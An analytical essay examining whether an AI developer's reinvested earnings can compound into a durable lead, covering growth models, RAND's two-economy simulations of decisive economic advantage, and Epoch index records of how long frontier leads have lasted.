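# Can one AI developer turn its earnings into a lasting lead?

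## How reinvested earnings could widen one developer's lead

In the reinvestment loop, revenue from artificial intelligence (AI) buys computing capacity, which yields better or more widely used AI models, which in turn bring in more revenue. The loop matters most for frontier developers, the companies whose best models are the most capable of the day or close to it, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their main input is compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, which analysts measure in chips, electrical power or operations. If the developer that earns the most can also buy the most compute, its lead may grow each time the loop repeats. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge and technology from a leader to everyone else through publication, hiring, copying or theft, works against this.

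### The loop step by step

A developer must divide its compute among competing uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, distinguishes compute for serving customers, for advancing the frontier and for safety research. A chip in use for one of these is unavailable for the others. Serving customers earns money immediately. Training and research earn nothing until a better model comes out, when the developer can charge more, attract more users or do the same work with fewer chips. The developer can spend any revenue left after running costs on more compute, then repeat the process with a larger stock.

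OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the company in nearly these terms. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue at $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion. The revenue figures are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company booked that year. Compute and revenue both grew about 3x a year, which kept the run rate at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt.

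Friar believes that more compute would have brought customers in faster, but the figures don't show whether compute drove demand. They would look much the same if soaring demand had persuaded investors to pay for the compute. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) listed product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships as separate supports for the company's growth. The distinction matters because only retained earnings, the profit that a company keeps and invests, make the loop pay for itself. Money from investors and lenders can buy the same compute, but a rival can raise it too.

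A better model can speed up the loop by getting more out of the compute that a developer already has. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped to optimise the software that serves customers and cut the cost of serving them by 20%. The delay between buying compute and earning revenue from it slows the loop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer therefore orders chips based on the revenue it expects, and a wrong guess can leave it with too little compute or with bills it struggles to pay.

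The cycle can continue only if extra compute keeps yielding useful output and the developer captures part of that output's value as revenue, instead of losing it all to customers through lower prices or to competitors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which compares frontier models with cheaper ones that trail them, states that a compute gap can keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough with scale to justify the spending. Otherwise, the gap may shrink. Anthropic is already relying heavily on both conditions. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute spending it has committed to.

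### Two developers compared

Take a leader with 2 units of compute and a follower with 1. The absolute gap between them is 1 unit. The lead ratio, the leader's quantity divided by the follower's, is 2:1. One can also express the lead as time. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now, and it equals the natural logarithm of the lead ratio divided by the follower's growth rate:

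time lead = ln(lead ratio) / growth rate

This formula uses the continuous growth rate, which is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a follower whose compute triples each year. A 2:1 lead is then 0.69 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If compute grows only 1.5x a year, the same lead is about 20 months. A slowdown that affects everyone equally lengthens the time lead without changing the ratio.

Three years of growth at different speeds take this pair to quite different places:

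| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Compute after three years | Absolute gap | Lead ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 54 and 27 | 27 | 2.0 | 7.6 months |
| 3x | 2.5x | 54 and 15.6 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 16 months |
| 2.5x | 3x | 31.3 and 27 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 months |

When both developers triple their spending each year, the gap grows from 1 unit to 27 over three years, but the ratio and the time lead stay the same. If the leader grows even modestly faster, the ratio compounds too. At 3x against 2.5x, it grows by 3 / 2.5 = 1.2x a year, so 2:1 becomes 10:1 in about 8.8 years. In the last row, the follower grows faster and draws level in under four years, yet the absolute gap after three years is still four times what it was at the start. A chart of spending in dollars would therefore show the leader pulling away until shortly before the follower overtook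 it.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a follower with better methods could in principle make up for having far fewer chips. At the frontier, however, the paper attributes most progress to scale and concludes that a developer is unlikely to sustain a lead without rapidly expanding its compute.

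### When size itself changes the growth rate

So far the growth rates have come from outside. The stronger version of the argument holds that being larger makes a developer grow faster, and a simple equation captures it:

dC/dt = aC^(1+e)

In the equation dC/dt = aC^(1+e), C is a developer's compute, dC/dt is the amount it adds per unit of time, a is a constant for how well it turns compute into more compute, and e determines how its size affects its growth. Dividing both sides by C gives the proportional growth rate, aC^e. If e is zero (constant returns), two developers with the same a grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their compute stays constant. If e is above zero (increasing returns), the larger one grows faster and the ratio widens. If e is below zero (diminishing returns), the larger one grows more slowly and the ratio falls towards 1:1.

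Even small values of e matter. Suppose the follower is growing 2.5x a year and the leader is twice its size. If e is 0.1, the leader's growth rate is 2^0.1 = 1.07 times the follower's, so the leader grows about 2.67x a year. If e is −0.1, the leader grows about 2.35x a year. The absolute gap between them still widens in that case, and would stop widening only if e fell to −1.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build growth models from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They note that their model fits a single AI firm as well as a whole economy. In the simplest version, new compute rises one for one with revenue, and 1+e is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute multiplied by the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability. Suppose 1% more compute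 adds 0.5% to capability. If 1% more capability adds 2.2% to revenue, the product is 1.1, e is 0.1 and the lead widens. If customers will pay a little less for that improvement, so that it adds only 1.8% to revenue, the product is 0.9, e is −0.1 and the lead narrows.

Nobody has measured these links well. Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calculation for a related loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research. They find that a one-point gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate without any growth in other inputs. They estimate that the actual figure is around 9% and rising. Their calculation leaves out revenue, partly because they expect economic loops to be slower, so it gives no value of e for the reinvestment loop. If the research loop became strong enough, it could produce an intelligence explosion, which is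 rapid progress driven by AI systems that do the research on their own successors.

Under the equation, two developers with the same a and the same e follow the same curve, one behind the other, with a constant delay between them. In the example with e at 0.1, the delay stays at about nine months however large the ratio becomes. The time lead lengthens only if the leader has the higher a, for instance because it earns more from each chip. But a fixed delay matters more the faster compute grows, and with increasing returns compute can eventually multiply several times over in nine months. This is why increasing returns matter so much in discussions of takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it and growth may speed up sharply.

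### Four claims about a growing lead

People who say the leading developer is pulling away may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the absolute gap in size between the leader and a smaller rival grows. This is true of almost any two growing companies of unequal size, including some pairs in which the smaller one is growing by a larger percentage. A stronger claim is that the ratio of their sizes grows. This is true only if the leader grows by a larger percentage than its rival, through either increasing returns or some advantage of its own.

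Whether rivals can catch up also depends on what they are able to do. To close a 2:1 gap within five years, against a leader that triples annually, a follower must grow about 3.4x a year. To close a 10:1 gap, it must grow about 4.8x a year. Both rates are possible on paper, but the follower would have to find the money, chips and customers. AIwire (2023), relaying documents that TechCrunch had obtained, reported that Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was inferring from a lead in models that nobody could reverse it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects to the same inference in arguments about national rivalry. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion,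 but the paper argues that this had not produced a durable gap in capability. Those figures are now old and concern countries rather than companies, but they show that a large advantage in resources need not carry over into models.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, states the third claim precisely. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

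The last claim is that the leader can dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Sytsma separates the capacity to dominate from the intent to do so. Dominance also depends on whom the leader is ahead of, because a developer ten times the size of its nearest rival could still be small beside everyone else put together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, tentatively estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. It thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their shares quickly over the next few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

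### What could break the loop, and how to tell

Four forces could stop earnings from turning into a lasting lead. Followers can avoid part of the leader's costs by copying, either by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Outside capital can give a follower more to spend than the leader earns. Suppliers of chips and data centres can ration what they sell to the leader, or charge so much that they capture its extra revenue. Governments can block acquisitions, order a company to share its technology or cap the compute that anyone may use. Copying already shows up in company accounts. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these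 customers probably include other AI labs training on answers from Anthropic's models.

Each part of the argument can be tested against a case. RAND's model of two competing economies tests which combinations of feedback and diffusion make a lead grow. The record of past leads between developers tests whether those leads, measured in time, have lengthened as spending rose. Anthropic's accounts test whether revenue can pay for compute, and the funding of its rivals tests whether earnings matter when investors will pay instead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a test of how much of a lead copying can erase and how quickly. The allocation of scarce chips tests whether the highest earner can buy the chips it wants.

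Older industries have a longer record than AI. Ford, IBM, Intel and the chip manufacturer TSMC all reinvested earnings in their leads, and their histories are evidence of how long such leads last and what ends them. The scenario in which one AI company outgrows the rest of the world helps estimate how far the ratio would have to go before dominance became possible. Antitrust cases are evidence of whether governments can act against a growing leader in time. Proposals to cap compute raise the question of whether a limit would let followers close the gap or keep them behind the leader.

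## RAND's 2026 model of when a lead grows or fades

Sytsma published the RAND model in February 2026. It describes two economies, a leader and a follower, that compete using artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any work a person can. The leader starts with a temporary advantage, such as better research organisations or fewer regulatory barriers. The equations determine whether its lead fades or keeps growing once that advantage is gone.

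In this framework, the size of a lead at any one time does not determine whether it is a decisive economic advantage, because a large lead may be fading and a small one growing. Sytsma adds that such an advantage need not be permanent, since a large shock or a policy change can make the two economies converge again.

### The three gap equations

Each gap in the model is the natural logarithm of a lead ratio, so a growing gap means a growing ratio. Parity is a gap of 0, and a 100:1 lead is a gap of 4.6.

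The main gaps are Δx, in the quality of AI technology; Δz, in deployment, meaning how much work AI does across the economy; and Δh, in hardware capacity. Each has an equation for its change per year:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary advantages in technology, deployment and hardware. In the simulations, they last between 3 and 24 months and then fade.

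The λ terms give the effect of each gap on its own growth. If λx is negative, technology spreads to the follower and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, because the follower also adopts AI and builds its own data centres.

The other parameters connect the gaps. β represents learning by doing, in which AI in use generates data and experience that improve the technology. Only AI that is running can do this, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment. τ reduces deployment when the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware allows. μ, the reinvestment term, measures how strongly a lead in income, Δy, adds to the lead in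 hardware.

Income depends on all of this and on ordinary capital such as factories and offices:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. In the fast-capital version of the model, investment responds immediately to productivity, and the equation simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz. If hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz, because AI can't produce anything without chips to run on.

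### Two ways for a lead to grow

Take the case in which hardware is plentiful, the temporary advantages have ended and technology does spread to the follower, so that λx is negative. Suppose the leader has a deployment gap of Δz. Learning adds βΔz a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes a fraction |λx| of it. The technology gap settles where the two are equal, at βΔz/|λx|. A technology gap of that size adds ρβΔz/|λx| a year to the deployment gap, which meanwhile loses |λz|Δz as the follower adopts AI. The deployment gap grows if it gains more than it loses, which is the case when

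βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Deployment improves the technology, and better technology leads to more deployment. The lead can grow even while the technology keeps leaking to the follower, provided the leader learns faster than its knowledge spreads. If λx is positive, the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds automatically.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income. The leader can learn only from the AI that its hardware can run, so learning adds βΔh to the technology gap, which settles at βΔh/|λx|. The income gap is now Δx + Δh, and the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware. Better technology therefore adds μβΔh/|λx| a year to the hardware gap. The existing hardware gap adds μΔh through the income it earns, and loses |λh|Δh as the follower builds. The total is positive when

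βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This is the reinvestment loop at the scale of a whole economy. Neither ρ nor λz appears in the condition, because eagerness to deploy AI makes no difference when there are no spare chips. Scarce hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead, since the follower earns less and can't afford to expand as fast. If μ were larger than |λh|, the hardware gap would grow on its own, and the lead would widen however quickly the technology spread. Sytsma's parameter ranges stop just short of that case.

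Once either condition holds in its own setting, the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially, so the ratio itself grows faster than exponentially. Each time the logarithm doubles, the ratio squares, so a lead of 2:1 becomes 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1. The doubling time depends on how far the parameters are past the threshold, and could be more than a century for an economy barely past it.

### Why slow capital only delays divergence

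In the slow-capital version, investment takes time. At first, a leader that is twice as productive earns only 1.6 times as much, because its workers and AI systems still have the old amount of capital to work with. The income ratio approaches 2:1 as capital builds up. At the depreciation rates Sytsma uses, 7% to 12% a year, half of that adjustment takes 8 to 14 years.

With plentiful hardware, though, capital appears in neither the technology equation nor the deployment equation. It affects how much income the leader gets from its advantage, but not the advantage itself. If deployment and learning are already widening the gap between the two economies, they keep widening it while capital catches up. The follower gains some years in which the income gap is smaller than the technology gap would suggest.

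Scarce hardware changes this, because income buys hardware and capital raises income. The full stability test is then longer, but part of it reduces to the earlier inequality, so a lead that meets βμ > λx(λh + μ) will also grow with slow capital.

### Four archetypes

Before running the simulations, Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of parameters. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and the links between them are weak. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The "development flywheel" combines rapid diffusion, with all three λ terms at −0.2, and very strong learning and deployment effects. The "intelligence explosion" is the only archetype with a positive λx. Putting the numbers into the two conditions gives the following:

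| Archetype | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Lead grows only if hardware is plentiful |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Lead grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Lead grows |

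The development flywheel (β = ρ = 0.9, μ = 0.1) has a large margin in both columns. With unlimited hardware, the logarithm of the lead would double about once a year. But at that speed the deployment gap would soon outgrow the hardware gap, which rises much more slowly in this archetype. Once hardware is scarce, each doubling takes about 4.5 years.

In the stable gap (β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, all λ terms at −0.15, μ = 0.05), scarce hardware keeps the lead from growing. If chips became plentiful, the logarithm of the lead would double about every five years. With scarce chips, the lead shrinks so slowly that half of it remains after about 32 years, which is why the gap looks stable over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. With stronger reinvestment (μ = 0.065 instead of 0.05), the same lead would start to grow.

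In the intelligence explosion scenario, μ is 0.15, above the maximum of 0.1 that Sytsma allows in the simulations. The scenario would also diverge at 0.1, because the self-reinforcing technology causes most of the divergence.

### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He did 500 runs for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds of capital adjustment. He recorded whether the gap was shrinking or growing, and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that ratio.

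| Length of head start | Runs that converge, fast / slow capital | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start barely changes the share of runs that converge. The initial advantage affects how far a lead has grown after 20 years, but not whether it grows, because the conditions for divergence do not contain φ, ξ or ψ. Slow capital similarly leaves the converging share near 20% but reduces the number of runs that reach the 100-fold gap.

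Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, technology was self-reinforcing (λx above zero) in 1,942. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove another 80, and the development flywheel alone drove only 2. The flywheel is rarely the sole driver because an economy that deploys AI quickly tends to run short of hardware, and reinvestment then determines whether the lead keeps growing.

The reinvestment loop is also slower. In a later summary of the work, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took as little as three years. Both medians cover only runs that reached that gap within 20 years, so including slower runs would raise them.

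### What a late response achieves

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still change the outcome after falling well behind. For each run that reached the 100-fold gap, he went back to the moment when the leader's income was five times the follower's, changed some parameters and ran the model forward again.

One package, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips and limits on supply chains and new infrastructure. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, tightens the hardware bottleneck and makes leads in technology and hardware erode faster. It kept the gap below 100-fold in 6.2% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and in 67.5% of the other runs. A version with changes 50% larger raised these figures to 11.5% and 92.8%.

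The difference follows from the equations. The medium package lowers λx by 0.04. If λx starts at, say, 0.3, technology is still strongly self-reinforcing afterwards. If λx is already negative, the package weakens every part of the hardware-reinvestment loop and can push it below the threshold. However, the percentages for runs without self-reinforcement are consistent with a total of only about 83 runs, so the 67.5% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

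"Ecosystem containment" represents technical standards, procurement rules and other measures that limit where the leader can deploy its AI. Its medium version kept the gap below 100-fold in only 0.6% of runs with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5% of other runs. It mostly changes ρ and λz, which don't affect divergence once hardware is scarce.

Staying below a 100-fold gap by year 20 is also a weak test of success for the follower. Under medium denial, the lead still grows in the development flywheel archetype, with βμ at 0.058 against 0.034, but the gap takes roughly 19 years to grow from 5-fold to 100-fold instead of 7. A run like that could count as a success for the follower in the simulations, even though denial had only delayed the 100-fold gap.

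Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. The runs with self-reinforcing technology support this, since strong denial works in about a quarter of them if it begins early, and that share falls quickly as the gap widens. The other runs support it less well, because strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at the 5-fold gap, switching from weak to strong denial raises the success rate from 30.1% to 92.8%.

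### How much weight the results can bear

An early AI lead becomes a 100-fold one in about half of the simulations, but this share is not an estimate of how likely that is in reality. The simulations draw from ranges that Sytsma chose, and he presents the results to show what the model can do, not to forecast.

The result depends most on the range for λx, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. About 62.5% of draws therefore assume self-reinforcing technology before the simulation begins. Roughly 78% of those runs reach the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the other 1,500 or so. Setting the chance of self-reinforcement at 10%, with everything else unchanged, would lower the overall share of runs that reach the gap from 50.6% to about 13%.

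There is little evidence for the upper limit of 0.50. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research could make software progress several times faster, and assumes a fourfold increase. At present rates, this adds 4.2 logarithmic units a year to the leader's progress. He assumes that half of this counts towards the general quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals imitate the leader. These assumptions give 0.53. If only an eighth remained, the limit would be about 0.26 and slightly less than half of the draws would be self-reinforcing.

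The calculation has a further problem. It yields an additional speed at which the leader would pull away by the same amount each year, whatever the existing gap, but in the equation λx multiplies the gap, so a larger lead grows faster. The two rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that point, the equation makes the lead grow more slowly than the estimates imply, and above it, much faster. Faster research at the leader would widen its lead, but the estimates don't show that the lead would accelerate as it does in the simulations. The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also puts the AI research loop below the strength at which progress would accelerate by itself.

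The range for diffusion may be too narrow at the other end. At −0.30, the follower closes half of a technology gap in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country in which diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month, or half of it in about six and a half months. Neither Gan's rate nor Sytsma's is a measurement. Gan chose his so that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped, and he measures capability on a different scale. Still, the result is sensitive to the rate of diffusion. With diffusion as fast as Gan's, the development flywheel archetype no longer diverges when hardware is scarce, because βμ is 0.09 and the right-hand side rises from 0.02 to about 0.13.

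Discussing DeepSeek in his summary, Sytsma writes that a follower can match the leader's models and still lack the infrastructure to use them widely, so economies might diverge even while capabilities converge. That is possible for a time, but within the ranges he uses, a hardware lead cannot fund its own growth without some technology lead. If copying were fast enough to remove the technology gap, the hardware gap would shrink too.

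The ranges for learning and deployment, by contrast, favor a growing lead. Without evidence to narrow β and ρ, Sytsma lets each take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the product λxλz cannot exceed 0.11 when λx is negative. As a result, about 86% of the draws without self-reinforcement meet the condition for a lead to grow when hardware is plentiful. Many of these leads do not grow when hardware is scarce.

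"Divergence" also covers some very small leads. About 28% of all runs diverge without reaching the 100-fold gap, and in these runs the leader's income at year 20 averages only 1.3 times the follower's. These runs formally count as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing. But the verbal definition requires that the follower be beyond recovery, and a 30% income lead after two decades seems unlikely to put it there.

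Two simplifications push the model towards extreme results. First, the strength of diffusion stays constant however wide the gap becomes, although a follower has more to gain from copying when it is far behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite size. Second, the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits an economy that deploys more AI. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that deployment adds less to income while people remain important, but that divergence can still occur. In the development flywheel archetype, halving the effect of deployment on income raises the right-hand side of the scarce-hardware condition only from 0.02 to 0.03, still far below the left-hand side of 0.09.

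### From two economies to two companies

The model contains only two blocs, with no alliances, neutral countries or third competitor. It describes the contest between the United States and China fairly well but the market for AI models poorly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, reports an index of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 10,000. The producers of frontier models scored about 5,539 in 2026 when grouped by nationality, but only about 490 in 2025 when counted as separate developers, which is roughly what twenty equal competitors would score. A follower among many developers can learn from all of them, and a leader that holds back one rival may lose ground to another.

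Diffusion between companies would need its own estimate. Sytsma's range draws on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which usually assume 15% a year. Two developers that hire from the same pool of researchers probably leak knowledge to each other faster than two rival states, since employees who change jobs bring a good understanding of what worked. λx would then be more negative than in most of Sytsma's runs.

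Customers could strengthen the leader's position. Two countries can both deploy AI at home without taking users from each other, but companies compete for the same users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of that competition, in which better AI attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. If developers learn from this data faster than it goes out of date, one of them takes the market even if they start out equal. This is the development flywheel at the level of companies, and it may be stronger there because the leader often gains users from the follower. The lead is also fragile in this theoretical model, because customers pay for quality relative to the alternatives. If the leader stops investing, what it has built quickly loses value.

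The hardware part of the model needs the largest changes to fit companies. Sytsma gives each bloc a separate stock of hardware, which grows with that bloc's income. Two companies with the same suppliers draw on a common supply, so chips that one buys may be unavailable to the other. Three cloud companies hold 63% of the market for the infrastructure on which AI models run, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical paper on the economics of AI developers, describes the case in which a developer's main investor also sells it computing capacity. If that developer is the leader, part of its income goes to a company that is free to supply or finance the follower.

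For a company, Δy would be the gap in revenue, and deployment would produce income less reliably than it does in the model. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) points out that projecting a developer's revenue from its computing capacity assumes that there is enough demand from paying customers and that revenue per gigawatt stays the same.

The reinvestment term μ could still be much larger than in Sytsma's runs. His range of 0.003 to 0.1 represents an economy investing between 0.3% and 10% of its output in AI infrastructure, the top being comparable to wartime mobilisation. Frontier developers spend a far larger share of their revenue on compute. If μ exceeded the rate at which a hardware lead erodes, the leader would pull away even from a follower with equally good models. But the hardware equation would also need a term for the difference in outside capital,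 and generous funding for the follower would make that term negative.

The intervention results would not apply to companies either. Full-stack denial relies on export controls and supply-chain restrictions, which a government can impose on a rival economy. A company that has fallen behind cannot impose them on its competitor and would have to persuade a regulator, supplier or investor to act for it.

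## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no other model, from OpenAI or anyone else, beat it. That remains the longest lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of what language models can do. In the June 2026 table from Epoch AI, which maintains the index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, and OpenAI's June 2023 update of the model scores 121.7. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scores 119.4, and Claude 2.1, released that November, scores 117.9. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024.

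Since then the top position has changed much more often. Epoch counts 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch is counting models, and one company can own several leading models in a row, so a developer's lead can last longer than any single model's.

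### How the index works

Leading models usually all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, or standard test, within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers the whole period since GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks, now more than fifty. It uses a statistical model to jointly estimate a capability score for every AI model and a difficulty for every benchmark. Results from models tested on several benchmarks show how difficult those benchmarks are relative to each other. If these results show that benchmark B is much harder than benchmark A, Epoch can compare a new model tested only on B with an old one tested only on A.

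The index's scale is arbitrary. Globaia, a group that publishes charts of AI trends, explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. The index can therefore measure a lead in time but not as a ratio. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

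Small differences in index scores are not very reliable. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, which changes old scores. GPT-5 nano, for example, scored 138.8 in one edition and 140.9 in another, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent ones to reduce that bias.

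### Changes of model and changes of company

In Epoch's table, the record passed from one company to another only eight times, well below the count of 17. In the other changes, OpenAI broke its own record. Anthropic and Google each took first place twice, and OpenAI took it back every time.

| Developer in first place | Model that took the lead | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 11.6 |
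| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February to April 2024 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April to June 2024 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June to September 2024 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 to March 2025 | 6.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March to April 2025 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April to November 2025 | 7.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November to December 2025 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 to mid-June 2026, when the table ends | 6.1 |

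In total, OpenAI held the record for about 33.5 of these 39 months, Anthropic for 4 and Google for 1.5. Even excluding GPT-4's first year, OpenAI led for 80% of the remaining time.

Some of these results depend on very small differences in score. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9. Counting Anthropic as the leader for a few hours that day would add two changes in which company leads. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, while Epoch's error range for each model runs from about 158 to 170. A slightly different edition of the index could have put Anthropic first from that day.

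Being first for most of three years is also compatible with being only slightly ahead. A better measure is how long another developer took to match each record, which is the time lead as defined earlier. For eight of OpenAI's records, the dates and scores give these delays:

| OpenAI model | Score | First match by another developer | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.6 |
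| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2.4 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 2.8 |

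After GPT-4, the delay stays between roughly two and four months, with no sign of growing. OpenAI's compute increased almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so the delays should have lengthened if the reinvestment loop had been widening its lead over everyone. However, rivals were also raising their spending.

The table understates OpenAI's lead over any particular rival, because four different companies have been the first to catch up at different times. Google matched o1 in 3.2 months, but Anthropic needed 5.1. A leader with several strong challengers has to stay ahead of whichever is fastest at the time. Developers of open-weight models are also close behind, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

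The second half of 2026 looks even more contested. By mid-November, Globaia had counted 12 changes of leader between companies since GPT-4, and the top score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two to four of those changes came in the five months after June, depending on how one counts 5 February. Before that, the lead had passed between companies about once every three and a half months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI responded on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. It has usually regained first place within weeks, but may or may not do so this time.

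### What a public ranking leaves out

Developers use their best models internally before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Two companies can therefore be level in a public ranking while one of them has a much better model it hasn't released. Leads in the ranking are measured from release dates, so if one developer waits longer than another to release its models, its true lead is longer than the ranking shows.

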